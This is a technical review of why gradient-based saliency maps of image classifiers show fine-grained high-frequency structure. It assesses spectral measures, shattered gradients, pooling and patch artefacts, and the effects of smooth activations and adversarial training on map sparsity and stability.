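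The ranking partly reflects each method's resolution rather than anything about the network. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which has only 7 by 7 cells on several of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, so its maps are smooth whatever the network has learned. Perturbation methods have a similar limit, because hiding a whole region gives every pixel in it the same credit. Only the gradient methods compute a separate value for each pixel, so only their maps can vary at 112 cycles per image. Comparisons between two gradient methods, or between plain gradients from two networks, don't have this problem.

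The slope also doesn't give the share of a map's power that is in fine detail, because outer rings contain more components and averaging around each ring doesn't account for this. Pure static, in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours, has equal expected power in every component, so its signature is flat. In a 224 by 224 image, about 80% of components lie above 56 cycles per image, half the maximum along a row. A map with a flat signature therefore has most of its power in fine detail.

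### Expected Frequency

Expected Frequency is a weighted average, like the 1.01 and 3.74 in the example. Mehrpanah and colleagues introduce it in their paper on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off:

Expected Frequency = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

Here ω is spatial frequency and S(ω) is the map's power spectrum, averaged around each ring of constant frequency and rescaled to sum to 1. A map with more of its power at high frequencies gets a higher value.

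Before taking the transform, they replace each pixel's value with its rank within the map, divided by the number of pixels. Four pixels with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Without this step, a few very large gradients could dominate the spectrum. They reason that the size of a gradient can be uninformative and that the order of the pixels matters more.

However, ranking magnifies tiny differences. In the four-pixel example, it makes the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 as large as the gap between 0.3 and 9. A map with a few strong pixels on an almost blank background can therefore get a high Expected Frequency from background variation that no viewer would notice. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that ranking is highly sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they average over 1,000 images to limit the effect.

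For plain gradients on ImageNet, they report these values, in the paper's scaled units:

| Network | Expected Frequency of the plain gradient |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.263 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 |

The ViT's value is about 16% lower, which agrees with the smoother gradients that Muzellec and colleagues describe. The paper reports very little spread between images, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which images were sampled. But the paper compares only one pretrained network of each type, and the two differ in many ways besides the use of attention.

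These values can only be compared between images of the same size. In the same paper, Expected Frequency is several times higher for 28 by 28 pictures of clothing than for 224 by 224 photographs. The power/frequency slope has the same limitation, and Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes between network layers of different sizes.

### What the spectra leave out

A saliency map can have a lot of high-frequency power without looking noisy. A power spectrum measures how much of each frequency a map contains but not where the waves line up, so very different pictures can have the same spectrum. A single bright pixel on a black background has equal power at every frequency, as static does on average. Clean outlines also contain high frequencies. On ResNet50, guided backpropagation has an Expected Frequency of 0.294, higher than the plain gradient's 0.263, even though its maps look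 much cleaner.

Averaging around rings can also hide regular patterns. Wróbel and colleagues report that gradient-based maps of vision transformers often contain grid-like artefacts, which they attribute partly to how these networks cut images into patches. A ViT-B16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a grid that follows their edges repeats 14 times across a 224-pixel image, which is only an eighth of the highest possible frequency. A transformer's map can therefore have a lower Expected Frequency than a ResNet's and still have an obvious grid.

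Two papers can also report different spectra for the same gradients if only one takes absolute values before computing the spectrum. For example, the alternating gradient (1, −1, 1, −1, …) has the highest possible spatial frequency, but its absolute values are all 1, which gives a uniform map.

The biggest limitation is that no measure of spatial frequency can show whether the fine structure is wrong. The alternating classifier's map looks like pure high-frequency noise, yet every entry in it is exactly right. A smooth map can also be worthless. As a control, Muzellec and colleagues placed a soft blob at a random position in an empty map, without using the network. To score it, they restored pixels to a blank image in the map's order of importance and averaged the class probability over the process. They then removed pixels from the full image in the same order and subtracted the average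 for this second process from the first. The blob scored −0.018, and the plain gradient scored 0.189.

Researchers who agree about the spectra still disagree about how to interpret them. Muzellec and colleagues call the high frequencies "artifacts" that contaminate the gradient, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues treat them as a sign that the network relies on high-frequency information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the method. Settling this requires experiments on the network, such as changing its layers or testing how its score responds to changes in an image's fine detail.

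## Where does the high-frequency structure come from?

The high-frequency structure has more than one source. Differentiation amplifies rapid variation in the class score, and in convolutional networks the downsampling layers add sharp patterns. The theorem about "shattered" gradients, which researchers often cite as another cause, describes how gradients differ between images, not between neighbouring pixels. The causes are least clear in vision transformers, which have no max-pooling.

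### Differentiation amplifies ripples

The derivative of sin(2πωx) is 2πω·cos(2πωx), so differentiating a wave multiplies its height by 2π times its frequency ω. Take a slow wave with a faint ripple on top:

f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.05·sin(2π·40x)

Its derivative is

f′(x) = 6.3·cos(2πx) + 12.6·cos(2π·40x)

The ripple is 5% as high as the slow wave but twice as steep, so it accounts for about 0.25% of the power in f and 80% of the power in f′.

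Mehrpanah and colleagues give the general result in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They write a network's output as a sum of waves in the pixel values. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so they describe the gradient as a high-pass filter. In terms of power, the rule is

average squared slope = 4π² · ∫ ω² · (power of f at frequency ω) dω

For the example, this gives 4π²·(1·0.5 + 1,600·0.00125) = 98.7, of which the ripple supplies 79.

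These are input-space frequencies, so they make a map look grainy through small differences in value between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a classifier's score is f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …, with one term for each pixel and brightness running from 0 to 1. Two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.5125 look the same to a person, but their gradients are +6.3 and −18.8, so the map shows a strong contrast where the photograph has almost none. The first gradient is also accurate only for very small changes in brightness. It is positive, but brightening that pixel to 0.5125 lowers the score by 0.08.

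SmoothGrad reduces this amplification. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cuts the ripple's slope from 12.6 to 0.5 and leaves the slow wave's slope at 6.3. Averaging squared gradients keeps the ripple, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. As the noise grows, the average squared slope of f settles at 98.7, and the ripple still accounts for 80% of it. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that averaging squared gradients filters out high frequencies in the same way as SmoothGrad, but their formula for this case is wrong.

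The high-pass result holds for any differentiable function, so it can't show how much ripple a trained network contains. A map can also be grainy without any ripple, as the alternating eight-pixel classifier showed. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn slow variation before fast variation during training. That would fit a small ripple on a large wave, but nobody can compute the full spectrum of a real classifier to check.

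### Shattered gradients

Deep ReLU networks vary very rapidly in input space, at least before training. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* using networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. They plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the plot of derivatives across inputs looked like a random walk, with similar derivatives at nearby inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with each derivative unrelated to the one before. The plot for a 50-layer residual network fell in between. Residual networks, such as ResNet50, have skip connections that add a block's input to its output.

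Balduzzi and colleagues also derived how fast the similarity shrinks with depth. In a plain ReLU network, the correlation between a unit's gradients on two different inputs is 1/2^L when the unit is L layers from the output. This is about 0.001 for ten layers and less than 0.000001 for twenty.

The proof treats the gradient as a sum over all paths from the unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. The weights are random with an average of zero, so the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients for two inputs can therefore be correlated only through paths whose ReLUs are all on for both inputs.

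Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs turns on half the ReLUs in every layer and that a quarter are on for both, as would be expected if each ReLU were on or off at random, independently for each input. A path through L layers is then open for a given input with probability 1/2^L and for both with probability 1/4^L. A path that is open for one input is therefore also open for the other with probability 1/2^L.

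Skip connections let gradients bypass the ReLUs. In the simplest residual network, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradients by 2 (1 from the skip route and 1 from the ReLU route) and their covariance by 1.5 (1 from the skip route and ½ from the ReLU route). The correlation after L layers is then (1.5/2)^L = (3/4)^L, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly than the 1/2^L of a network without skip connections.

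The decay is much slower in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread across a batch of images. The outputs of later layers have a larger spread, so batch normalisation shrinks them more and their ReLU routes count for less. If the network also multiplies each ReLU route by a factor β, the correlation is about 1/(β√L). A 100-layer network with β = 1 keeps a correlation of 0.1. With β = 0.1 it keeps 0.7. (The short formula would give 1 here, because it is accurate only when β√L is well above 1.)

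This result doesn't explain why a saliency map is grainy. It applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also compares the gradients of one unit on different inputs, whereas a map shows the gradients of many pixels on a single input.

The same method of counting paths gives a different result for the gradients at two pixels of one image. In a fully connected network with random weights, paths from different pixels begin with different weights, so the two gradients are uncorrelated even with only one hidden layer. The saliency map is therefore already white noise at that depth, and adding layers can't reduce the correlation further.

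The 1/2^L rule doesn't apply to two nearly identical images either, because they turn on nearly the same ReLUs. If 99% of the ReLUs that are on for one image are also on for the other, the correlation is 0.99^L, or about 0.6 at 50 layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues checked their result on convolutional networks, using small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They took the gradients for 256 images at a time and measured how closely the set resembled white noise. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections. But this test also compares gradients across different images, so it doesn't show how the gradients at neighbouring pixels in one image are related.

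Direct measurements of spatial frequency don't follow the pattern that shattering would predict. In their paper on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks of varying design on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Depth made little difference to the high-frequency part of the maps' spectra. Skip connections increased it slightly, and batch normalisation generally increased it a lot. They note that their result for skip connections is in tension with the earlier finding that these connections reduce gradient noise, and leave the question for future research. Both findings can be true, because theirs concerns neighbouring pixels in trained networks and the earlier one concerns different inputs to untrained networks.

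### Max-pooling and stride

Layers that shrink the image have a more direct effect on the map. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole derivative to one position, while average-pooling spreads it evenly over the window. Suppose a 4 by 4 array passes through pooling with 2 by 2 windows, and the derivative arriving at each of the four outputs is 1:

| Values going forward | Derivatives with max-pooling | Derivatives with average-pooling |
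|---|---|---|
| 1  3  2  0 | 0  1  0  0 | ¼  ¼  ¼  ¼ |
| 2  0  1  5 | 0  0  0  1 | ¼  ¼  ¼  ¼ |
| 4  1  0  2 | 1  0  0  0 | ¼  ¼  ¼  ¼ |
| 0  2  3  1 | 0  0  1  0 | ¼  ¼  ¼  ¼ |

When the derivatives arriving at a pooling layer in the backward pass are all equal, average-pooling keeps them equal. Max-pooling passes each derivative only to the largest value in its window and gives the other values zero, which produces isolated spikes. With non-overlapping 2×2 windows, three quarters of the resulting power is variation around the average. The zeros are correct, because a small change to a value that isn't the maximum has no effect on the output.

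Strided convolutions can also create high-frequency patterns. The stride is how far a layer's filter moves at each step. A filter three positions wide with a stride of 2 covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers positions 3 and 5 twice but positions 2, 4 and 6 only once. If its weights and the incoming derivatives are all 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the values 1, 2 and 4 repeat in a checkerboard-like pattern. A filter four positions wide with the same stride covers every position twice, except those at the ends, and leaves no such pattern.

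Muzellec and colleagues looked for these effects in real networks. They followed the gradient backward through a ResNet50 and measured its power/frequency slope at every layer. They saw no strong high-frequency pattern close to the prediction. Checkerboards appeared once the gradient had passed back through a layer that shrinks the image, and high-frequency power built up towards the input. The slope jumped at the boundaries between blocks, where the shrinking happens, and stayed roughly level within each block. Muzellec and colleagues credit Odena and colleagues (2016) with observing that adjusting the stride can reduce checkerboard patterns.

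An untrained ResNet50 gave a similar curve. The architecture can therefore produce the pattern without any learning.

The jumps in slope are weak evidence on their own, because the array changes size at the same points and slopes can't be compared between arrays of different sizes. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling is a better test, because it allows a comparison at the same layer and size. With average-pooling, the checkerboards faded and the gradients had much less high-frequency power.

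However, Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the strided convolutions and max-pooling in the ResNet50, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two. Some high-frequency power remained after the change, and they suggest that it may come from striding.

VGG16 allows a cleaner test, since max-pooling is the only operation in its convolutional part that shrinks the image. Muzellec and colleagues found that the convolutions in a trained VGG16 reduced the gradient's high-frequency power within each block, and that each max-pooling layer increased it again. With average-pooling, the gradient had less high-frequency power just after a pooling layer than after a convolution. The gradient of an untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency power than that of the trained one.

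Max-pooling layers with a stride of 1, which doesn't skip any positions, added less high-frequency power than those with a stride of 2. A stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. So the high-frequency power depends on skipping positions as well as on choosing a maximum.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max-pooling, not training, causes the high frequencies in these gradients. The VGG16 results are good evidence that max-pooling is a major cause, but they don't show that it is the only one. Mehrpanah and colleagues also reduced the fine detail by replacing ReLUs with smoother functions.

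### A theorem connecting the two kinds of frequency

In the ripple example, small differences in brightness turned rapid variation in the score into grain in the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this happens in general. Their theorem is that, for photograph-like images, the spatial and input-space spectra have matching tails, meaning that power falls off in the same way at the highest frequencies. A network whose score changes more sharply should therefore have grainier maps.

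The proof replaces the network with a simpler model called a kernel machine, which scores an image by its similarity to the training images. This is a standard approximation for very wide networks. For ReLU networks, the similarity function, or kernel, resembles the Laplace kernel exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between two images. The Laplace kernel has a sharp point at d = 0, whereas a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²), is rounded there.

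Mehrpanah and colleagues then keep just one training image, arguing that more would change the amount of power but not how fast it falls. They compare its brightness with that of the explained image along a line of pixels. They assume that the two brightness curves cross and that their difference is nearly linear near the crossing. As a result, d passes steadily through zero along the line, and the map follows the slope of the kernel.

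For example, suppose the training image has a brightness of 0.5 everywhere and the explained image gets brighter from left to right:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of explained image | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Difference d | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, Laplace kernel | 0.74 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.74 | −0.61 |
| Gradient, Gaussian kernel | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.55 | −0.78 |

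The Laplace kernel gives a sudden jump between pixels 2 and 3, although the image changes by the same amount at every step. The Gaussian kernel gives a gradual change. A jump contains a lot of high-frequency power, so the Laplace kernel has the heavier high-frequency tail across pixels as well as in input space.

Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel approximation should be treated with caution. They also argue that the assumed crossing is very likely in practice, because a real training set contains many images.

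A more serious weakness is that the proof applies the kernel to each pixel's difference separately, whereas a kernel normally compares two whole images using a single overall distance. With a single distance, the chain rule makes the gradient at each pixel proportional to that pixel's difference d, whatever the shape of the kernel. In the example, both kernels would then give a smooth ramp from pixel 1 to pixel 5, with no jump. The proof therefore doesn't establish the link for ordinary kernels, even if the other assumptions hold.

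The experiments support the theorem better than the proof does. In convolutional networks trained on four image datasets, smoother versions of the ReLU produced maps with less fine detail, as the theorem predicts. But a vision transformer, ViT-B16, showed the opposite when trained from scratch on Imagenette. The plain gradient's Expected Frequency was higher with GELUs (0.248) than with ReLUs (0.239), although GELUs are smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel.

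### Patches and windows in vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues say that transformers lack both max-pooling and striding, and suggest this as a reason transformers have smoother gradients. But the standard ViT does use striding. It multiplies every patch by the same weights, which is the same operation as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width.

In the backward pass, the gradient within each patch is a weighted sum of the same fixed templates, with weights set by the later layers. Nothing makes the right edge of one patch match the left edge of the next, so seams can appear. For example, if patches are four pixels wide, the only template is (1, 2, 3, 4), and every patch receives a backward signal of 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. It drops from 4 to 1 at every border, whatever the image shows there.

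*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes a visual comparison that fits this explanation. The maps from a ViT-B/16 had a visible structure of 16 by 16 pixel patches, and those from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did not. Unlike ordinary saliency maps, these maps showed which pixels of a training image most affected a measure of its influence on a test prediction, averaged over 20 noisy copies. The comparison also doesn't measure how strong the patch structure is.

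Aziz Bacha and Thomas George, who ran that comparison, attribute the structure to the patch step. Each pixel in a patch has its own weights, so the gradient can vary from pixel to pixel inside the patch, as it does in the example above. Their claim that the patch step limits the map's resolution to the size of a patch is therefore too strong.

Some newer transformers add a second kind of boundary. Swin, for instance, restricts attention to small windows of the image and shifts them between layers. Nishankar and colleagues say such windows can leave visible artefacts along their edges in gradient maps, but they don't measure how common or strong the artefacts are.

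Nishankar and colleagues report that VarGrad, the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, can be very unstable. They measured this with Max-Sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. VarGrad scored 73.5 on Swin-B but 0.86 on PVT-v2, a transformer that doesn't use windows, though they point out that a few extreme images dominate the 73.5 average. They suggest that the instability may arise because noise pushes patches across the edge of a window. That can't be literally true, because a patch's position determines its window and the noise changes only brightness.

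The plain gradient gives little support to the idea that windows are the main problem:

| Network | Max-Sensitivity of the plain gradient |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.89 |
| Swin-B | 1.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.69 |

The least stable maps come from ViT-B/16, which has no windows. Its Max-Sensitivity score is about three and a half times that of ResNet-50, yet Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a lower spatial frequency for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may have used differently trained versions of these networks and Max-Sensitivity also reflects changes in a map's overall pattern. It still suggests that a map can be fairly smooth across the image and yet change a lot when the image changes slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between the two kinds of frequency.

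Patch borders alone are also unlikely to explain all the fine detail in a transformer's map. ViT-B16 has no max-pooling, but its Expected Frequency is not far below ResNet50's. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that a different mechanism may produce the high frequencies in transformers, and propose measuring how attention and normalisation layers each change the gradient's spectrum.

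## Is the fine structure noise, or does it show what the network uses?

Most of the fine structure in a plain gradient map accurately shows how the class score responds to very small changes in those pixels. But much of it may have little to do with how the network tells ordinary photographs apart, and people find it hard to read. Researchers who call the structure "noise" can mean that it incorrectly shows how the score responds to the pixels, that it marks pixels that aren't useful for the task, or that people can't make sense of it.

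A classifier of eight-pixel images shows how a map can be true of the network's function and still be useless for the task. Let the score be

S = 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2x₅ + 2x₇.

The gradient of the score S is (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0), and every entry is exact. Suppose that in real photographs neighbouring pixels come in equal pairs, so that x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and so on. On every such photograph, S equals x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈, so a second classifier with that sum as its score would make the same decisions. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is smooth. Accuracy on these photographs therefore can't favour either classifier during training. The alternating pattern is a real property of the first classifier, but it doesn't change how any photograph is classified.

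Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are similar but not equal, so fine detail could still matter to a real network. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The Taylor test

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether fine detail in the gradient helps to predict a network's output on nearby images. If ε is a small change to the image x, the gradient gives the forecast

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x).

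They made this forecast with the full gradient and with low-pass-filtered versions of it. The cut-offs ran from 224, which removes nothing, down to 5, which keeps at most 121 of the 50,176 frequency components in a 224 by 224 map. They then divided each error by the error of the full gradient.

For comparison, Muzellec and colleagues made the same forecast with uninformative controls: all zeros, the real gradient's values in shuffled order, uniform random noise, and a soft blob at a random position. On ResNet50, the filtered gradients did almost as well as the full gradient and better than the controls. On ConvNeXt and ViT, the zero and shuffled gradients produced errors about ten times as large as the most heavily filtered gradient did. They conclude that the high frequencies are "non-informative and can be considered as noise".

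This conclusion depends on which changes to the image they tried. Their description of the test doesn't give the spatial pattern of ε, and the pattern matters because the part of the gradient that the filter removes affects the forecast only if ε itself contains high frequencies. For the first eight-pixel classifier, a low-pass filter turns the gradient (2, 0, 2, 0, …) into (1, 1, 1, 1, …). How good the filtered forecast is then depends entirely on the change:

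| Change to the image | Size of the change in score | Error with the filtered gradient | Error with a zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel rises by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Odd pixels rise by 0.1, even pixels fall by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 | typically 0.40 | typically 0.28 | typically 0.40 |

The filtered gradient has half the power of the original. It works perfectly for a uniform change in brightness, but no better than a zero gradient for an alternating change.

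Judging by the controls, ε can't have been a uniform change in brightness. If it had been, only the sum of the gradient's values would have mattered. Shuffling the values within a map doesn't change their sum, so the shuffled gradient would have done as well as the real one.

Independent noise at every pixel is also unlikely. With such noise, the error would grow with the square root of the power the filter removes. For the zero gradient to have ten times the error of the most heavily filtered one, the filter could have removed at most 1% of the gradient's power, leaving at least 99% of it in at most 121 components. That is hard to reconcile with the large high-frequency content the same researchers found in gradient maps.

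The tested changes were therefore probably mostly smooth. If so, the test shows that low frequencies are enough to predict the effect of smooth changes, which is true of any gradient, and it could not have detected sensitivity to fine patterns. Repeating the test with only high-frequency changes would show whether the network is sensitive to them.

### Random patches and irrelevant features

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) give a different argument for calling the structure noise. They list three earlier explanations: the noise might accurately show scattered pixels that matter to the network, it might come from sudden jumps in the gradient of a ReLU network, or saturation might hide the pixels that do matter. They complain that researchers had built many methods on these ideas without testing them.

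To test the first idea, they put a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values in the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image and trained a convolutional network on those images. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed. The plain gradient was still clearly above zero inside the patch, so they call the map "untruthful".

This shows that a gradient map can mark pixels that are useless for the task, but not that the map is wrong about the network. A gradient above zero means that changing a patch pixel would change the score, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that. In the version that Kim and colleagues used for measurements, every image had the same patch. Those pixels never varied during training, so the network had no chance to learn to ignore them. Kim and colleagues also warn that the result doesn't imply that all the noise in a map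 corresponds to irrelevant features.

Kim and colleagues think the fine structure appears because networks fail to discard irrelevant features in the forward pass. They took 100 correctly classified images, marked the object in each by hand or with a software mask, and blanked out the activations for the object or the background a few at a time. Blanking out the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than blanking out the background did. Yet the filters seemed to respond about as often to background as to objects, though this was judged by eye. When background features pass through the ReLUs, the gradient can flow back through them. Small gradient values in late layers can then grow as the backward pass multiplies them by each layer's weights.

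Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks most of these paths. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's forward value by the gradient arriving there and passes the gradient back only if the product is large enough. In most of their comparisons, RectGrad passed back only the gradients with the top 2% of products in each layer. At the end, it multiplies the result by the image.

They tested the ranking of pixels by masking some of them, training new networks on the masked images and measuring accuracy. In "remove and retrain" they masked the pixels that a method ranked highest, and in "keep and retrain" the pixels it ranked lowest. Lower scores are better in both:

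| Ranking of pixels | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Ranking individual pixels by the plain gradient did no better than ranking them at random, which is strong evidence that the gradient's ranking is a poor guide to where the useful information is. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, so it can't show what the original network depended on. It also puts grainy maps at a disadvantage, because masking scattered pixels leaves visible neighbours that carry much the same information.

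RectGrad's advantage on the first test comes mostly from multiplying by the image, since gradient × input does nearly as well. But the multiplication also makes pixels with values near 0 almost vanish from the map, as it does in gradient × input. These are the mid-grey pixels, because ImageNet classifiers usually receive pixel values centred on 0. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) illustrates the problem with photographs of great grey owls and proposes dropping the final multiplication.

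### Small changes that move the score

One reason to take the fine structure seriously is that a gradient is an exact derivative. Backpropagation doesn't estimate it from samples, so there is no measurement error to show up as noise.

Adversarial examples show that the sensitivity has consequences. These are images that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most e, the change that moves the score furthest, as long as the gradient stays about the same, is to raise every value with a positive gradient by e and lower every value with a negative one by e. The score then moves by

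e · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … ),

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradient's entries. Take a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and an average gradient size of 0.01. Changing one value by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, moves the score by about 0.00004. Changing all 150,528 values in the right directions moves it by about 5.9, which could easily change the label.

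The attack copies the signs of the gradient, so a grainy gradient produces a grainy alteration, which is hard to see. Ordinary networks have little defence against this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), a repeated version of the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 90.9% to 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 1.6% on Imagenette.

These attacks show that the network's score responds to patterns a person would overlook, but not that the network relies on those patterns to classify unaltered photographs. In the eight-pixel example, an attacker could exploit the first classifier's alternating gradient, even though the two classifiers behave the same on every photograph. A low-pass-filtered gradient could therefore accurately predict how the score responds to ordinary, smooth changes but miss its response to the changes an attacker would choose.

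### Training with a smoother ReLU

If the fine structure comes from the network's function, changing the function should change the structure. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU with a smoother curve called softplus:

softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^(βu)) / β

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. The slope of softplus changes gradually, and the parameter β controls how quickly. With β = 0.9, the slope is 0.29 at an input of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.71 at 1. As β grows, the curve approaches the ReLU.

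They trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes, which they count as separate datasets. They used ten random seeds on each of the four datasets. On average, the Expected Frequency of the plain gradient rose with β on all four. On Imagenette it was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202, or 48% lower, with the smooth version.

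SmoothGrad lowered the value only to 0.286 on the ReLU network and barely changed it on the smooth network, from 0.202 to 0.196. Switching to the smooth network therefore reduced the value more than averaging the ReLU network's gradients over noisy images did, and left little for the averaging to remove.

Since the plain gradient is the same calculation in both cases, the difference must come from what the networks compute. This is good evidence that the method doesn't add the grain. But because the cleaner map explains a different network, a user can't learn from it whether the fine structure in the original network's map mattered.

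The networks were also not very accurate. Smooth versions learn more slowly, so to keep the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a validation accuracy of 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette. The ordinary Imagenette network that Bhusal and colleagues trained reached 96.3%.

When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, or passes through the data, the trend in the spectra was less clear and the smoother networks had lower accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy to the networks' reduced ability to learn high-frequency information, which would suggest rapid variation in the score is useful for the task. But training difficulties could also explain it, because researchers have well-tested ways to set the initial weights of ReLU networks but not of these smoother ones. The vision transformer described earlier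 had a slightly higher Expected Frequency with a smoother activation, which is another reason not to generalise from these networks.

### Adversarial training and sparse maps

Adversarial training changes the network more directly. For each training image, the procedure searches for the small alteration that increases the network's error most, then trains the network on the altered image. This is meant to make the network resist attacks, but it also affects saliency maps. In *SAM*, an early study of this effect, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that changing an arbitrary setting, in some cases only the random seed, changed the maps from many attribution methods. The maps were more stable for networks trained to resist small pixel changes than for ordinary networks.

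Other researchers noticed around the same time that these networks also have sparser maps, with most values close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. By the formula for the attack, changing each pixel by at most e can move the score by about e times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum.

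Penalising the sum of absolute values favours sparse gradients. Suppose two pixels both signal the class, but the second is 0.9 times as strong as the first. The score must rise by 1 when the signal appears, so the weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1. The sum |w₁| + |w₂| is smallest at (1, 0), which ignores the weaker pixel. If the attacker is instead limited in the total squared change, the penalty is on √(w₁² + w₂²). This is smallest at about (0.55, 0.50), which uses both pixels.

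Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In their theorem, the number of training images and hidden units grows without limit, while the size of the permitted alterations and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. A subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable error. Among classifiers with that error, it minimizes a combination of complexity and average gradient size, measured by the sum of absolute values. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and its training objective is identical to standard adversarial training only for certain ways of measuring error.

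To measure sparsity, they use the Hoyer score:

Hoyer score = (√d − (sum of absolute values) / √(sum of squares)) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of values in the gradient. The score is 0 if all the values have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. When trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, a one-hidden-layer network scored 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the objective from the theorem. Larger alterations in training also gave sparser gradients in deeper networks, namely ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. When the attacks had a limit on total squared change instead, the Hoyer score of ResNet18 either fell or hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

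A sparse map isn't necessarily smooth. The Hoyer score ignores where the values are, so shuffling all the pixels in a map leaves the score unchanged. Pure static the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with normally distributed values, would score about 0.21, similar to the adversarially trained network's maps. The evidence that these maps are also better organised is visual. In Lunk and colleagues' example, the map for a hummingbird goes from unstructured noise to a clearer, sparser picture as the network changes. The maps for the wrong labels "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on the same photograph also become clearer, so a well-organised map doesn't necessarily mean that the class is present.

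### Adding feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues tried to make saliency maps stable as well as sparse by adding a smoothing block to adversarially trained networks. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps, so the original detail can still pass through.

Their reasoning starts from a single-layer model with score H(w·x). They show that the gradients at two images x and x′ differ by at most

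(largest curvature of H) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A function that curves less thus has more stable maps. This bound doesn't apply to a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero and so has no finite limit on its curvature. It motivates the smoothing block but doesn't prove that the block will work.

They compared three kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures sparsity, with higher values for sparser maps. Relative Output Stability measures how much the map changes compared with how much the class scores change, so lower is better. ROAD measures how far accuracy falls after removal of the highest-ranked pixels, so higher is better. These are the results for the plain gradient on two of the datasets:

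| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: Relative Output Stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
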